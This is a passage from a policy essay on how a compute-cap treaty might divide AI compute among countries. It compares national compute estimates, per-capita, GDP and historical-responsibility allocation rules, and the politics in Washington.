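Much of the gap could come from the different dates of Epoch's and CAICT's data. World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and at that rate chips more than four years old make up about 1 per cent of the total. Nearly all the compute in Epoch's 2025 count was therefore newer than CAICT's data. Most of it was also sold after October 2022, when the United States began restricting sales of the best chips to China.

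The two groups also counted different things. CAICT added up six years of AI chip shipments and multiplied each year's number by the average performance of such chips. This method counts chips in small server rooms, which a list of clusters can easily miss. But CAICT describes the average in the same words for China as for the world, so it may have used one figure for both, which would overstate China's compute if its chips are slower than average. The error could be large, because China received 18 per cent of the world's AI chips between 2022 and mid-2026 but less than 10 per cent of the computing power, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data.

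A count of shipments may also leave out chips that companies such as Google design for their own data centres. CAICT converted everything to 32-bit precision, while Epoch AI uses 8-bit precision where a chip supports it. With fewer bits, a chip stores each number less exactly, which AI developers can usually accept in return for speed. Some chips speed up more than others at low precision, so the choice of precision changes countries' shares as well as the total.

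A year later, CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* counted AI servers instead of chips. China's share fell to 45 per cent and the American share rose to 28 per cent. Combined with CAICT's world totals, these shares imply that American AI compute more than tripled in a year while China's grew by 85 per cent. Much of that jump probably came from the new method, so it is hard to put much weight on the original 52 per cent.

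Epoch's cluster figures, by contrast, may understate China's compute. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. For many sites, Epoch's researchers also had to infer the number of chips from the reported power supply.

The newest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records and data on domestic production to work out where AI chips went, so it doesn't require finding each cluster. It puts 72 per cent of the compute supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself.

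| Estimate | United States | China | What an equal per-capita share would do to China's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT, 2020 | 19% | 52% | Cut it by about two-thirds |
| CAICT, 2021 | 28% | 45% | Cut it by about 60% |
| Epoch AI, clusters in May 2025 | 75% | 15% | Raise it by about 15% |
| Epoch AI, chips supplied since 2022 | 72% | 10% | Raise it by about 70% |

A Chinese ministry that wants to show the country's progress has reason to prefer the first row, but a Chinese diplomat who wants a larger allotment should prefer the last. If China makes a per-capita claim to compute, other governments will presumably cite its own think tank's older figures against it.

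### Location, ownership and use

A chip, its owner and its user may be in three different countries. Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, has several large data centres whose tenants are probably Chinese companies. ChinaTalk estimates that such sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added the equivalent of about 700,000 H100 chips between January and October 2026. Nearly all of these sites' capacity is in Johor.

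If a treaty counted chips against the limit of the country where they are located, Malaysia would be far over its limit. Malaysia has about 0.4 per cent of the world's people, so even if the world total had reached 40 million H100-equivalents by then, its equal share would be only about 170,000. Its government could reasonably complain that the chips serve people in China. Agarwal and Narain made a similar complaint about forests that poor countries cleared for exports. China could answer that Malaysia earns the rent and can switch the machines off.

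Counting compute by user instead of location would raise China's share. ChinaTalk estimates that about a fifth of the compute China uses is rented abroad, so China's share would rise from 10 per cent to 12 or 13 per cent, still below its 17 per cent of world population. The American share would probably fall, because American data centres serve users all over the world. The size of that fall is hard to estimate, since a company may send a user's question to whichever site has room.

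Counting compute by owner would not measure what people in each country actually receive. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, wherever it was located, at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use.

The distinction also explains some apparent disagreements about China. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that the chips China had bought, smuggled, made or accessed remotely came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That would be 16 per cent of Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million. ChinaTalk believed at the time that more than a third of China's compute was remote. Excluding remote compute, China's share is about 11 per cent, close to Epoch's figure.

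A colleague of the first article's author also got 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but started from the work that China's AI systems do. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second figure depends heavily on an assumed rate of chip use. ChinaTalk estimated that the workload needed at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that only 20 per cent of China's chips were in use at any moment. The plausible range for that share was 10 to 30 per cent, which gives a total of 1.9 to 5.6 million.

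Smuggling adds further uncertainty. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. If the customs figures missed all of these, China's share would be closer to 15 per cent than 10. Measuring compute by electricity makes less difference. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11 per cent, using Epoch's ownership data in gigawatts. None of these corrections lifts China clearly above an equal share or brings the United States close to one.

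### Seventeen times the average

Published figures for compute per person are rare. A February 2020 position paper by Liang Hua, chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, included a chart comparing countries. *Fourth Revolution and the Bottom Four Billion*, Kshetri's book about technology and poverty, reproduces it. The chart covers computing power in general, in gigaflops (billions of operations a second) per person, and predates nearly all of today's AI chips.

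A rough current version requires only division. The table uses rounded populations, and its last column applies the newest shares to Stanford HAI's world total.

| | Share of people | Compute, May 2025 | Times world average per person | Compute, newest | Times world average per person | H100-equivalents per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2% | 75% | 18 | 72% | 17 | 35,700 |
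| China | 17.2% | 15% | 0.9 | 10% | 0.6 | 1,200 |
| Everyone else | 78.6% | 10% | 0.13 | 18% | 0.23 | 480 |
| World | 100% | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 | 2,100 |

The two sets of shares come from different methods, so the rise from 10 to 18 per cent for everyone else doesn't show that these countries are catching up. The American share of newly supplied compute has been rising. Banyan Hill puts it at 60 to 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

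Based on the newest shares, the United States has 29 times as much AI compute per person as China and about 75 times as much as the rest of the world. The gap with China is far smaller for carbon dioxide, as Americans now emit less than twice as much per person.

"Everyone else" is also a very mixed group. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of only 32 countries that host very large AI data centres. Most of the others must have close to zero AI compute.

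An equal per-capita rule would give the United States about 720,000 of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so it would lose 94 per cent of its compute. China would get 2.9 million, India 3 million and Africa 3.2 million. India's share would be about 60 times the ceiling that the American chip quotas would have set for it. The largest Indian project in Epoch's 2025 list, a one-gigawatt data centre that Reliance Industries plans to build in Gujarat, would have roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, so India's share would cover more than two of them.

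Small, rich countries with large plans would get far less compute than they intend to build. Epoch's list includes a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, planned for 2030, with a very rough estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents, which is more than Stanford HAI counted in the whole world. The United Arab Emirates has about 11 million people, so its equal share of Stanford HAI's count would be 23,000 H100-equivalents.

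### Other ways to divide the total

The next table compares the equal share per person with the main alternatives, as percentages of world compute. The GDP row uses rounded shares of world output at market exchange rates, and the row for equal national shares divides the total among the 193 members of the United Nations.

| Rule | United States | China | Everyone else | Of which India | Of which Africa |
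|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | 72 | 10 | 18 | Small | Very small |
| Share of GDP | 26 | 17 | 57 | 4 | 3 |
| Half grandfathering, half per capita | 38 | 14 | 48 | At least 9 | At least 9 |
| Equal per-capita share | 4 | 17 | 79 | 18 | 19 |
| Equal share for each country | 0.5 | 0.5 | 99 | 0.5 | 28 |

China gets the same share by GDP as by population. Both are a clear improvement on what it has, but the GDP rule would leave the United States with six times as much as the per-capita rule would. A Chinese negotiator who cared only about China's own allotment would have no reason to ask for equal shares per person, and would probably find the GDP rule easier to sell. India would get more than four times as much by population as by GDP. The alliance that China and India formed over carbon therefore has less to hold it together here. (If statisticians adjust GDP for local prices,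 the shares are about 15 per cent for the United States, 19 for China and 8 for India, which gives China a slight preference for GDP.)

One argument for allocating compute by GDP is that richer economies have more use for it and can pay for the electricity and engineers it needs. Raffel (2026), in *Estimating public cluster FLOPS vs. GDP*, plotted about 80 publicly available clusters and found that countries' public investment in compute follows GDP to some extent, with Finland, Switzerland, Italy, Germany and the United States well above the trend. But a rule based on GDP gives the least to the countries that most need growth, and if AI makes economies grow faster, an early lead in compute would increase a country's later allotments.

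Giving every country an equal share is hard to defend as a way of serving people. Each government would get about 89,000 H100-equivalents, which is 61 per million people in India but nearly nine per person in Tuvalu, a country of about 10,000. More than four-fifths of the world's compute would belong to countries without a very large AI data centre.

Grandfathering has a familiar problem with the base year. If negotiators based the shares on chips supplied from 2022 to 2024, the United States would get a little over 60 per cent. If they chose the first half of 2026, it would get 78. Any government that expected such a rule would have reason to buy chips quickly before the count. (Whether earlier investment should instead count against a country is a separate question.)

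### How quickly could shares become equal?

No American government would agree to scrap 94 per cent of the country's AI chips. Under contraction and convergence, though, countries reach equal shares gradually, and for compute the total need not contract. If the United States kept its present compute while all growth took place elsewhere, its share would fall to 4.2 per cent once the world total was 17 times today's. World AI compute grew 2.6-fold over the past year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and at that rate it would reach that total in three years.

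This is much faster than anything the carbon schemes offered, but it assumes other countries could finance, power and use all those chips. It also assumes rapid growth, which a compute cap is usually meant to prevent. If the cap let the total grow by 20 per cent a year, the same process would take between 15 and 16 years. If the cap froze the total, other countries could gain only what the United States gave up. CAICT assumes that servers last about six years, so the United States could reach an equal share within that time by not replacing most of its machines. A country can retire chips on this schedule much more easily than it can replace its power stations, though its companies would lose just as much of their position.

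### Compute for answering questions

Counting by person suits inference fairly well, since a country's need for it grows with its population. But simple answers aren't very scarce even now. At Bornstein and Bedi's estimate of the operations per answer, an H100 running at half speed could produce 54,000 answers a day. If all the world's AI chips did nothing else, there would be about 110 answers a day for each person. With chips distributed as they are now, Americans would have 1,900 each, people in China 65 and people elsewhere 26, which is still more than most people would ask for.

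The inequality matters more for demanding work. If reviewing a patient's medical history or writing a program takes an AI agent a thousand times as much compute as a simple answer, an American could have about two such tasks done each day, while someone outside the United States and China could have one done every five or six weeks. With an equal share, everyone could have one done every nine days.

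This makes the claim somewhat like the one about subsistence emissions. If people need only a modest amount of AI for health and education, a guaranteed minimum would meet that need and take far less compute from the United States than equal shares would. But if AI agents come to do much of the world's paid work, a minimum would not be enough, because a country with a hundred times as much compute per person could do a hundred times as much of that work per person.

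A country's need for compute doesn't depend only on its population. A country with few people online could not use its full allotment for years. According to ChinaTalk, China also uses inference for video recommendations and surveillance, and a government that uses its allotment to watch its citizens has weak grounds for claiming it on the basis of their needs. As with carbon permits, when governments receive a share on their people's behalf, it may not reach those people.

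Operations per second are also a poor measure of what an inference chip can do, because memory and the speed of connections between chips matter too. By Epoch's index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the past year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw compute. Two countries with equal FLOP allotments could therefore get quite different amounts of useful work from them, and the one with newer chips would usually get more. A fair per-person rule would have to measure something closer to the answers the chips produce.

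People also don't need the chips to be in their own country. A clinic in Nairobi can use a model that runs in Ireland, if the connection is good and the price is low. This weakens the case for allotting chips to each country and strengthens the case for guaranteeing access to AI services. However, access that another government can cut off is worth less than a data centre at home.

### Compute for training models

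The per-person claim works badly for training, because a larger population doesn't need a larger training run. Suppose a treaty allowed 10²³ training operations a year for every million people, and each country used its whole allowance on one run.

| Country or group | Population | Largest yearly run | Compared with India's |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.45 billion | 1.45 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| United States | 345 million | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | About a quarter |
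| Switzerland | 9 million | 9 × 10²³ | 1/160 |
| African Union, pooled | 1.55 billion | 1.55 × 10²⁶ | Slightly more |
| European Union, pooled | 450 million | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | About a third |

With an equal share per person, India could train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American rules. Switzerland's largest model would use less than a tenth of the roughly 10²⁵ operations that went into GPT-4. If the treaty raised the allowance until Switzerland could train a model with 10²⁶ operations, India could train one with 1.6 × 10²⁸. Whatever the allowance per person, India could use about 160 times as much compute as Switzerland.

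Equal compute allowances per person would also fail to treat people equally, because one model can serve a whole population. Equal carbon allowances give an Indian and a Swiss the same amount each, but equal training allowances would give every Indian access to a model trained with 160 times as much compute as the Swiss one. If the aim is to treat people equally, each country should be allowed the same amount of compute to train a model, as a uniform ceiling on training runs would do.

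If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, Switzerland could build the equivalent of India's current model in four to five years. But India's allowance would also go further by then, so Switzerland would still be four to five years behind. Small countries could therefore still train models, but they could never reach the frontier on their own.

A per-person rule would also let the governments of the most populous countries do the largest training runs, so someone who fears a race between a few powerful states would be unlikely to choose it as a remedy.

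Very few countries would currently have any use for a training allotment. According to a chart by Poleg, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models in Epoch's database of notable models. Other countries might still want an allotment to bargain with, or to build models in their own languages without depending on a foreign company.

### Pooling and trading

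Small countries could answer part of the objection by pooling their allowances. All of Africa together could match India, as the table shows, and no member would lose by sharing the resulting model, since each could have a full copy. Sharing control would be harder, because fifty-four governments would have to agree on where to put the chips, what the model may do and who may change it. They would also have to trust the host country not to keep the best version for itself.

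Pooling works best when everyone joins. The whole world's allowance in the example is 8.2 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for one run more than five times the size of India's. Each country could then use the same model, and population would no longer matter. But this would be a joint project to build a common model, and its members would need votes rather than training shares.

Trading suits inference much better. Suppose the world total stayed at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, countries received equal shares per person, and the right to run one H100 for a year cost a hypothetical $1,000. The United States would buy about 11.6 million rights for $11.6 billion a year. That is about 1 per cent of the nearly $1 trillion a year that Epoch AI estimates is invested in AI, and American companies could keep all their machines. India could earn up to $3 billion a year, or about $2 a person. If the price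 rose to $25,000, roughly what the chip costs, the American bill would be $290 billion a year.

Equal shares would move compute between countries if the rights to run chips were expensive, but at low prices they would change very little except who gets paid. India's claim to equal compute would then in practice be a claim to a small income from selling its rights. Its government might prefer to keep some rights for its own hospitals and companies, but to use them it would still need someone to sell it chips.

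Trade would undo the limit on training. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted, so it doesn't matter for the climate who buys the permits. But a thousand small training runs do not add up to one frontier model. A company that bought other countries' training rights could combine them in a single run far larger than any country's own allowance, which is presumably what the cap was meant to stop. Any trade in training rights would also need a ceiling on each run, and once that ceiling exists, the national shares add little protection.

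A treaty could therefore set one ceiling for all training runs and divide only inference by population. But the same chips do both. If India had its equal share of 3 million H100-equivalents in one linked system and ran them at half speed, it could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 18 hours. Inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing, or the treaty would have to limit how many could be linked together. A cluster of 2,000 H100s, the smallest that ChinaTalk counts as useful for frontier training, would need about three years for the same run. A limit of that size would leave plenty of chips for inference, but companies that now serve their users from much larger sites would have to break those sites up.

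## Can past compute or AI investment be counted as historical responsibility?

Equal shares per person don't account for how countries came to have the compute they have. Besia's negotiator could add that Arland's companies built the systems that made people want a limit, and that they did so for profit, after public warnings, and without asking the people elsewhere who now share the danger. She might argue that whoever creates a risk and gains from it should bear the burden of containing it, so Arland should accept most of the restrictions. Her case resembles Henry Shue's argument about countries that gained an unfair advantage from their emissions.

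To turn this into a share of the burden, she needs a quantity to add up, as Brazil added up emissions. The obvious candidates are past investment in each country's AI companies and the compute each country has used.

### The money spent so far

In 2025, private investors put 23 times as much into American AI companies as into Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI. From 2013 to 2025 as a whole, the American total was less than six times the Chinese total.

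| | Private AI investment, 2025 | Per person | Private AI investment, 2013–25 | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion | $830 | $757.3 billion | $2,200 |
| China | $12.4 billion | $9 | $131.8 billion | $93 |
| United Kingdom | $5.9 billion | $86 | $34.1 billion | $490 |
| India | $4.1 billion | $3 | $15.4 billion | $11 |
| Israel | $3.6 billion | $360 | $18.5 billion | $1,850 |

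(The figures per person use rounded populations.)

Including past years' AI investment increases China's share of responsibility relative to the United States, compared with counting 2025 alone. Including past carbon emissions had the opposite effect. Chinese AI companies raised most of their money earlier, so 2025 accounts for 9 per cent of China's thirteen-year total but 38 per cent of the American total. A Chinese diplomat who wanted the United States to bear most of the burden of a limit would do better to cite only 2025. Investment per person is also similar in Israel and the United States, though Israeli companies train almost none of the frontier models.

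These totals come from the data company Quid, which tracks financing rounds for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. They leave out China's government guidance funds, which the state sets up to earn a return and serve its priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Adding that amount would more than double China's total, to about $316 billion, and the American total would then be less than two and a half times as large. The combined figure is rough because the periods differ and Quid may already have counted some rounds that included a state fund.

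The American total also leaves out a great deal. Quid counts money that AI companies raise from investors, so it misses what a company like Google spends on data centres out of its own revenue. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts such spending at hundreds of billions of dollars a year across the industry. The federal government has contributed far less, about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, by Stanford HAI's count.

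The table divides responsibility between the two countries alone, using each of these measures.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment in generative AI, 2025 | 99% | 1% |
| All private AI investment, 2025 | 96% | 4% |
| AI compute supplied since 2022 | 88% | 12% |
| Private AI investment, 2013–25 | 85% | 15% |
| The same, plus the public money above | 71% | 29% |
| The public money alone | 10% | 90% |

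(The last two rows compare American contracts and grants with Chinese state investments, which are different kinds of spending.)

Money is also hard to assign to a country. The backers of Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres, include SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi. In December 2025, Microsoft pledged to invest $17.5 billion in AI infrastructure in India, more than private investors had put into Indian AI companies since 2013. If a treaty assigned spending to the country where it occurs, an American company's decision could more than double India's historical responsibility.

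### Why most of the history is recent

Compute seems a better thing to count, since a cap would limit it directly. But a historical measure adds little when nearly all the history is recent. If yearly use is multiplied by *g* every year, then:

latest year's share of all use to date = 1 − 1/*g*

years of flat use that would equal all use to date = *g* / (*g* − 1)

If compute use triples each year, the latest year makes up two-thirds of all use to date, whereas if emissions grow by 2 per cent a year, the latest year makes up only about 2 per cent of the total. If a cap then held compute use at the latest year's level, the world would use as much in the first 18 months of the cap as in all the years before it. Emissions capped in the same way would take 51 years to match their earlier total.

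Tripling is a round number, and measured rates vary. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Over longer periods, it estimates that total AI chip capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and the capacity of Nvidia's chips alone 2.3-fold a year since 2019. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown faster, by 4.1-fold a year since 2010.

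| What is growing | Yearly growth | Latest year's share of the total | Flat use that equals the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions (illustration) | 1.02-fold | 2% | 51 years |
| Nvidia chip capacity | 2.3-fold | 57% | 21 months |
| New AI capacity since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 60% | 20 months |
| Round assumption | 3-fold | 67% | 18 months |
| Total AI chip capacity | 3.3-fold | 70% | 17 months |
| Training compute of notable models | 4.1-fold | 76% | 16 months |

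(The calculation assumes steady growth and chips that are equally busy every year. A cap that froze use at the rate on its first day, instead of the average for the year before, would shorten these times. With 2.5-fold growth, 20 months would become 13.)

None of these rates changes the conclusion. Suppose Arland did all the world's AI computing until three years ago, and Besia has matched it ever since. If total use grows 2.5-fold a year, Arland's share of all use to date, and so of historical responsibility, has already fallen to 53 per cent. If the two countries had been emitting carbon dioxide instead, with emissions growing by 2 per cent a year, Arland would still be responsible for 97 per cent of the total.

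If compute use grows 2.5-fold a year, the last five years contain 99 per cent of all use, so negotiators would have little reason to fight over the start year, as climate negotiators did over 1850 and 1990. They would fight over the closing date instead, because moving it one year later would multiply the total by two and a half. Because recent use makes up nearly all of the total, Epoch AI's count of chips supplied since 2022, with 72 per cent in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, works equally well as an estimate of present and accumulated shares.

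Counting past use can still hurt a country that is far above its equal share. Suppose a treaty holds world use at the latest year's level of 100 units for ten years, so it allows 1,000 units in total. If use had been growing 2.5-fold a year, past use, including the latest year, adds about 167.

| Rule | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | 720 | 100 | 180 |
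| Equal per-capita share | 42 | 172 | 786 |
| Cumulative per-capita entitlement | −71 | 184 | 887 |

Counting past use would put the United States in deficit, because it has already used nearly 29 years' worth of its equal share. China would gain only 7 per cent from the change. The per-capita rule alone would give Chinese negotiators most of what they could hope for, and adding history would make that rule even harder for Americans to accept.

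Subtracting past use is also harder to justify for compute than for carbon. Each past tonne of carbon dioxide took up part of a fixed budget, but the operations that Arland's chips performed last year don't reduce the number that Besia's chips can perform next year. Besia therefore can't complain that Arland has used up its share, only that Arland's past computing has given Arland better models, skilled engineers and a lot of revenue, and left everyone else with a danger.

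### Effective compute, capability or risk?

Brazil's negotiators would probably have rejected both investment and compute as measures of responsibility, since they wanted to measure the effects of emissions instead of their causes. Compute is a crude guide to danger. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute, all of them American, probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to uses such as choosing what people see on Instagram, so a country's total can be large because its companies sell a lot of advertising.

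Effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms, reflects what a model can do more closely than raw compute does. It also puts even more of the historical total in recent years. If chip capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 7.5-fold, so the latest year makes up 87 per cent of the cumulative total.

It is also hard to decide who is responsible for the algorithms. Kyle Chan testified to a congressional committee on China that Chinese developers have worked on storing models' numbers with fewer bits, largely because they lack chips. Moonshot AI designed one of its models to run at four bits. Under an effective-compute rule, such efficiency gains would increase China's responsibility. If an American company then copied the method, American responsibility would also rise, even though the idea was Chinese.

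*Calculating historical contributions to climate change* (Höhne and Blok, 2005) compares indicators on three criteria: whether they count past emissions, whether they give less weight to emissions that have partly left the air, and whether they include effects still to come. Only two indicators in the comparison, both new, meet all three. A similar indicator for AI would have to give old models very little weight, because models can be retired quickly. OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, less than four years after announcing them. But other developers also learned from GPT-3 how much a model could gain from being larger, and that knowledge hasn't faded. It is hard to see how one discount rate could account for both the models' short use and the lasting knowledge.

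China is much closer to the United States in AI capability than in chips. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 and DeepSeek's latest model scored 145. The scale has no natural zero, so nobody can turn these scores into percentages of responsibility, and a treaty would need another rule. Counting only the first country to reach each level would assign nearly all the responsibility to the United States, while counting every country that reaches it equally would raise China's share to about half.

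Besia's real concern is risk, and the leaders' models don't always create the most of it. Suppose an Arland company builds the first model that can carry out serious cyberattacks, and keeps it behind strict safeguards. Seven months later, a Besian company publishes an equally capable model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards. The Besian model would probably have come later without Arland's work, but criminals would have had to wait for someone else to publish a model if the Besian company hadn't. Each country can argue that the other made the larger difference, and they have no equivalent of a climate model to settle the dispute.

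This example is plausible. In October 2026, the most capable downloadable model on Epoch AI's cyber index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, it matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

A drafter who wanted an effect-based measure would probably settle for the compute used in very large training runs. That excludes Instagram and most other harmless uses, and inspectors can count it. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* already does a version of this count, dividing models with developers in several countries among those countries. His chart covers only the models in one database and can't show how a company used or protected a model after training it.

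### How much do followers gain?

In the climate debate, nobody knew how to calculate the credit that early industrialisers could claim for technology that latecomers used, but researchers have tried to measure the equivalent for AI.

In December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese AI companies were six to seven months behind American ones, and would have been 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. It relies largely on a calculation by IFP, an American think tank. The top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even if one includes what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how models have improved with compute in the past, this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP attributes 6.5 months of catching up to adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its model on a rival's answers without permission.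 (Distillation can also be legitimate. As CNAS (2026), another think tank, points out, OpenAI offers its customers tools for it.)

A sixteenfold advantage in compute is four doublings. If each doubling saves the same number of months, catching up by 6.5 months is equivalent to two doublings. Following the leaders would then help Chinese companies as much as having four times their present compute.

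The total gain may be larger, because distillation is only one way to follow. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. A company that waits a few months can buy training data much more cheaply, copy methods that others have tested, and learn from research papers, gossip or spies. ChinaTalk also suspects that the American lead is about two months longer than it looks, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months.

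Others think distillation matters less. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by an employee of the AI company Zyphra, argues that Chinese developers use distillation because it is cheap, and could pay Chinese experts to write training data instead. It also argues that distilled data mostly gives a model its starting point, and that the big improvements come later, when developers reward the model for answers that a computer can check. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* takes the middle view that distillation can help a company enormously with a skill it has no good way to train, but that the benefits are very uneven.

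Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* also argues that copying is unlikely to make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Even a company that immediately knew how a rival's new model worked would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. Chinese companies such as MiniMax still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could copy their rivals' findings.

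The most vocal claims come from companies that compete with Chinese developers. Anthropic says that Chinese developers have come close to American ones only because of their talent, loopholes in the export controls, and distillation attacks. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic also says its new defences have cut the data distillers can collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If that is right and the defences last, followers will gain less from distillation in future.

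If the 6.5-month estimate is roughly correct, an American negotiator could ask for a credit, arguing that China has had much of the benefit of American spending without paying for it. But by the same estimate, Chinese models would otherwise have arrived about half a year later, so American companies are partly responsible for any danger those models create. The negotiator could not consistently claim the credit while denying that responsibility. Chinese ideas for saving compute have also spread to American companies, though in ChinaTalk's view American innovations far outnumber them.

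The credit would in any case count mainly against China. A country needs its own chips, engineers and AI companies to follow the leaders closely, and Kenya has few of these. Kenyans do benefit from free models that others have paid for, but access to those models doesn't bring Kenya within seven months of the frontier.

If followers gain this much from the leaders, a limit on the leaders would slow the followers too. ChinaTalk gives the example of American companies holding back each new model for another six months. Chinese companies would go about six months without new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. A limit that fell mostly on the United States would therefore reduce its lead less than one might expect, even if China signed no agreement.

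### Is the investment a harm?

Every tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet, whatever it was emitted for, but a dollar of AI investment may do no harm. In 2025, for example, investors put more than $22 billion into AI companies in healthcare and drug development, according to Stanford HAI. Besia's negotiator could reply by counting only the investment that makes models more powerful. But the closest category in the data, worth $143 billion, combines AI infrastructure, models, research and governance, so her total would include money spent on making AI safer.

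It is also unclear how much the leaders have gained. Stanford HAI cites research by the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators have historically kept only about 3 per cent of the total benefit from major technologies, with most of the rest going to users. The United States ranks only 24th in generative AI use, at 28 per cent of the population, compared with 61 per cent in Singapore and 54 per cent in the United Arab Emirates. This weakens the argument that countries should pay because they benefited, at least when it comes from a country like Singapore, where use is high. But use rises strongly with income, so the poorest countries can still say they have gained very little.

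### Should governments answer for companies?

American companies and their investors paid for most past AI compute, and an American official might argue that the government can't owe anything for their decisions. But private companies also dug up and burned much of the coal, and climate negotiators still counted the carbon by country. Governments tax AI companies, decide what they may build, and decide who may buy the chips, as Washington has done with its export controls.

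The official would also be unwise to press the point. If only public money counts, the known figures put nine-tenths of the responsibility on China. That result may appeal to Washington, but it shows that the measure is flawed, because few people would believe that China had done nine times as much as the United States to create the risks of frontier AI.

### What did the builders know?

Nineteenth-century mill owners could not have known what coal would do to the climate, but leading AI developers cannot claim the same ignorance of AI's risks. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If AI compute use has grown 2.5-fold a year, about 96 per cent of the total has come since then. By contrast, more than half of the carbon dioxide emitted between 1850 and 2019 came before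 the UN's first climate report in 1990.

This makes the plea of ignorance very weak, though not worthless. Experts still disagree about how serious the danger is, and some signatories thought it safer for cautious developers to lead than to leave the frontier to others. Someone who doubts the danger can also fairly say that a warning does not amount to knowledge. But a government that accepts a compute cap has presumably stopped doubting it, and can hardly excuse its companies on the grounds that the evidence was uncertain when they built the systems it now wants to limit.

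A Chinese or Emirati company that began training large models in 2024 knew at least as much about the risks as OpenAI did in 2019. The argument that responsibility depends on knowing the risks therefore supports holding everyone, including latecomers, responsible for recent compute use in proportion to how much they used.

### Data and labour from elsewhere

The leaders had help from other countries in building these systems. They trained their models on text and pictures by people all over the world, and hired many researchers who had studied abroad. Stanford HAI finds, however, that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told CNA that low-paid workers in Kenya and Nigeria label data to improve language models. He calls the pattern "digital extractivism", because the profits go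 to a few American and Chinese companies while poorer countries bear many of the costs.

An American might conclude that responsibility should be spread just as widely, but that seems wrong for the labellers, who had no say in what the companies built and received very little of the profit. A bricklayer isn't to blame if the owner turns the building into an unsafe factory. The researchers are a harder case, since many knew about the dangers and earned a great deal. But India has already lost the engineers who left for California, and a treaty that held it responsible for their work would add to that loss.

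Their contribution gives these countries a claim, but compute is an odd way to meet it. If a company has underpaid its labellers in Nairobi, it owes them better wages, and giving Kenya's government extra chips would not compensate them.

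## Whom would these claims persuade, and in what form?

An agreed cap on compute would need the consent of at least the United States and China, which together have about four-fifths of the world's AI compute. Other countries matter too, because any of them could host data centres that those two had agreed not to build. An argument that persuades one government may put off another, and how well it persuades depends a lot on exactly what the claimant asks for.

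### Washington

American policy aims to keep the country's lead in AI. The US government's *AI Action Plan* page describes "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", and RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* quotes the administration's aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". When Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). Two weeks later, just after a summit with Xi, he rejected working with China on AI, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

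An official who thinks this way would see a population rule as a transfer of power. Paying $45 billion a year under Agarwal and Narain's carbon scheme would have been expensive, but it would not have changed which country was strongest. Equal shares of compute per person would cut the American share from 72 per cent to 4 and give India more than four times the new American share. American companies could buy other countries' rights, but China and India would hold more than a third of the world total. Part of the American lead would then depend on rights leased from China, its main rival, which could refuse to renew them.

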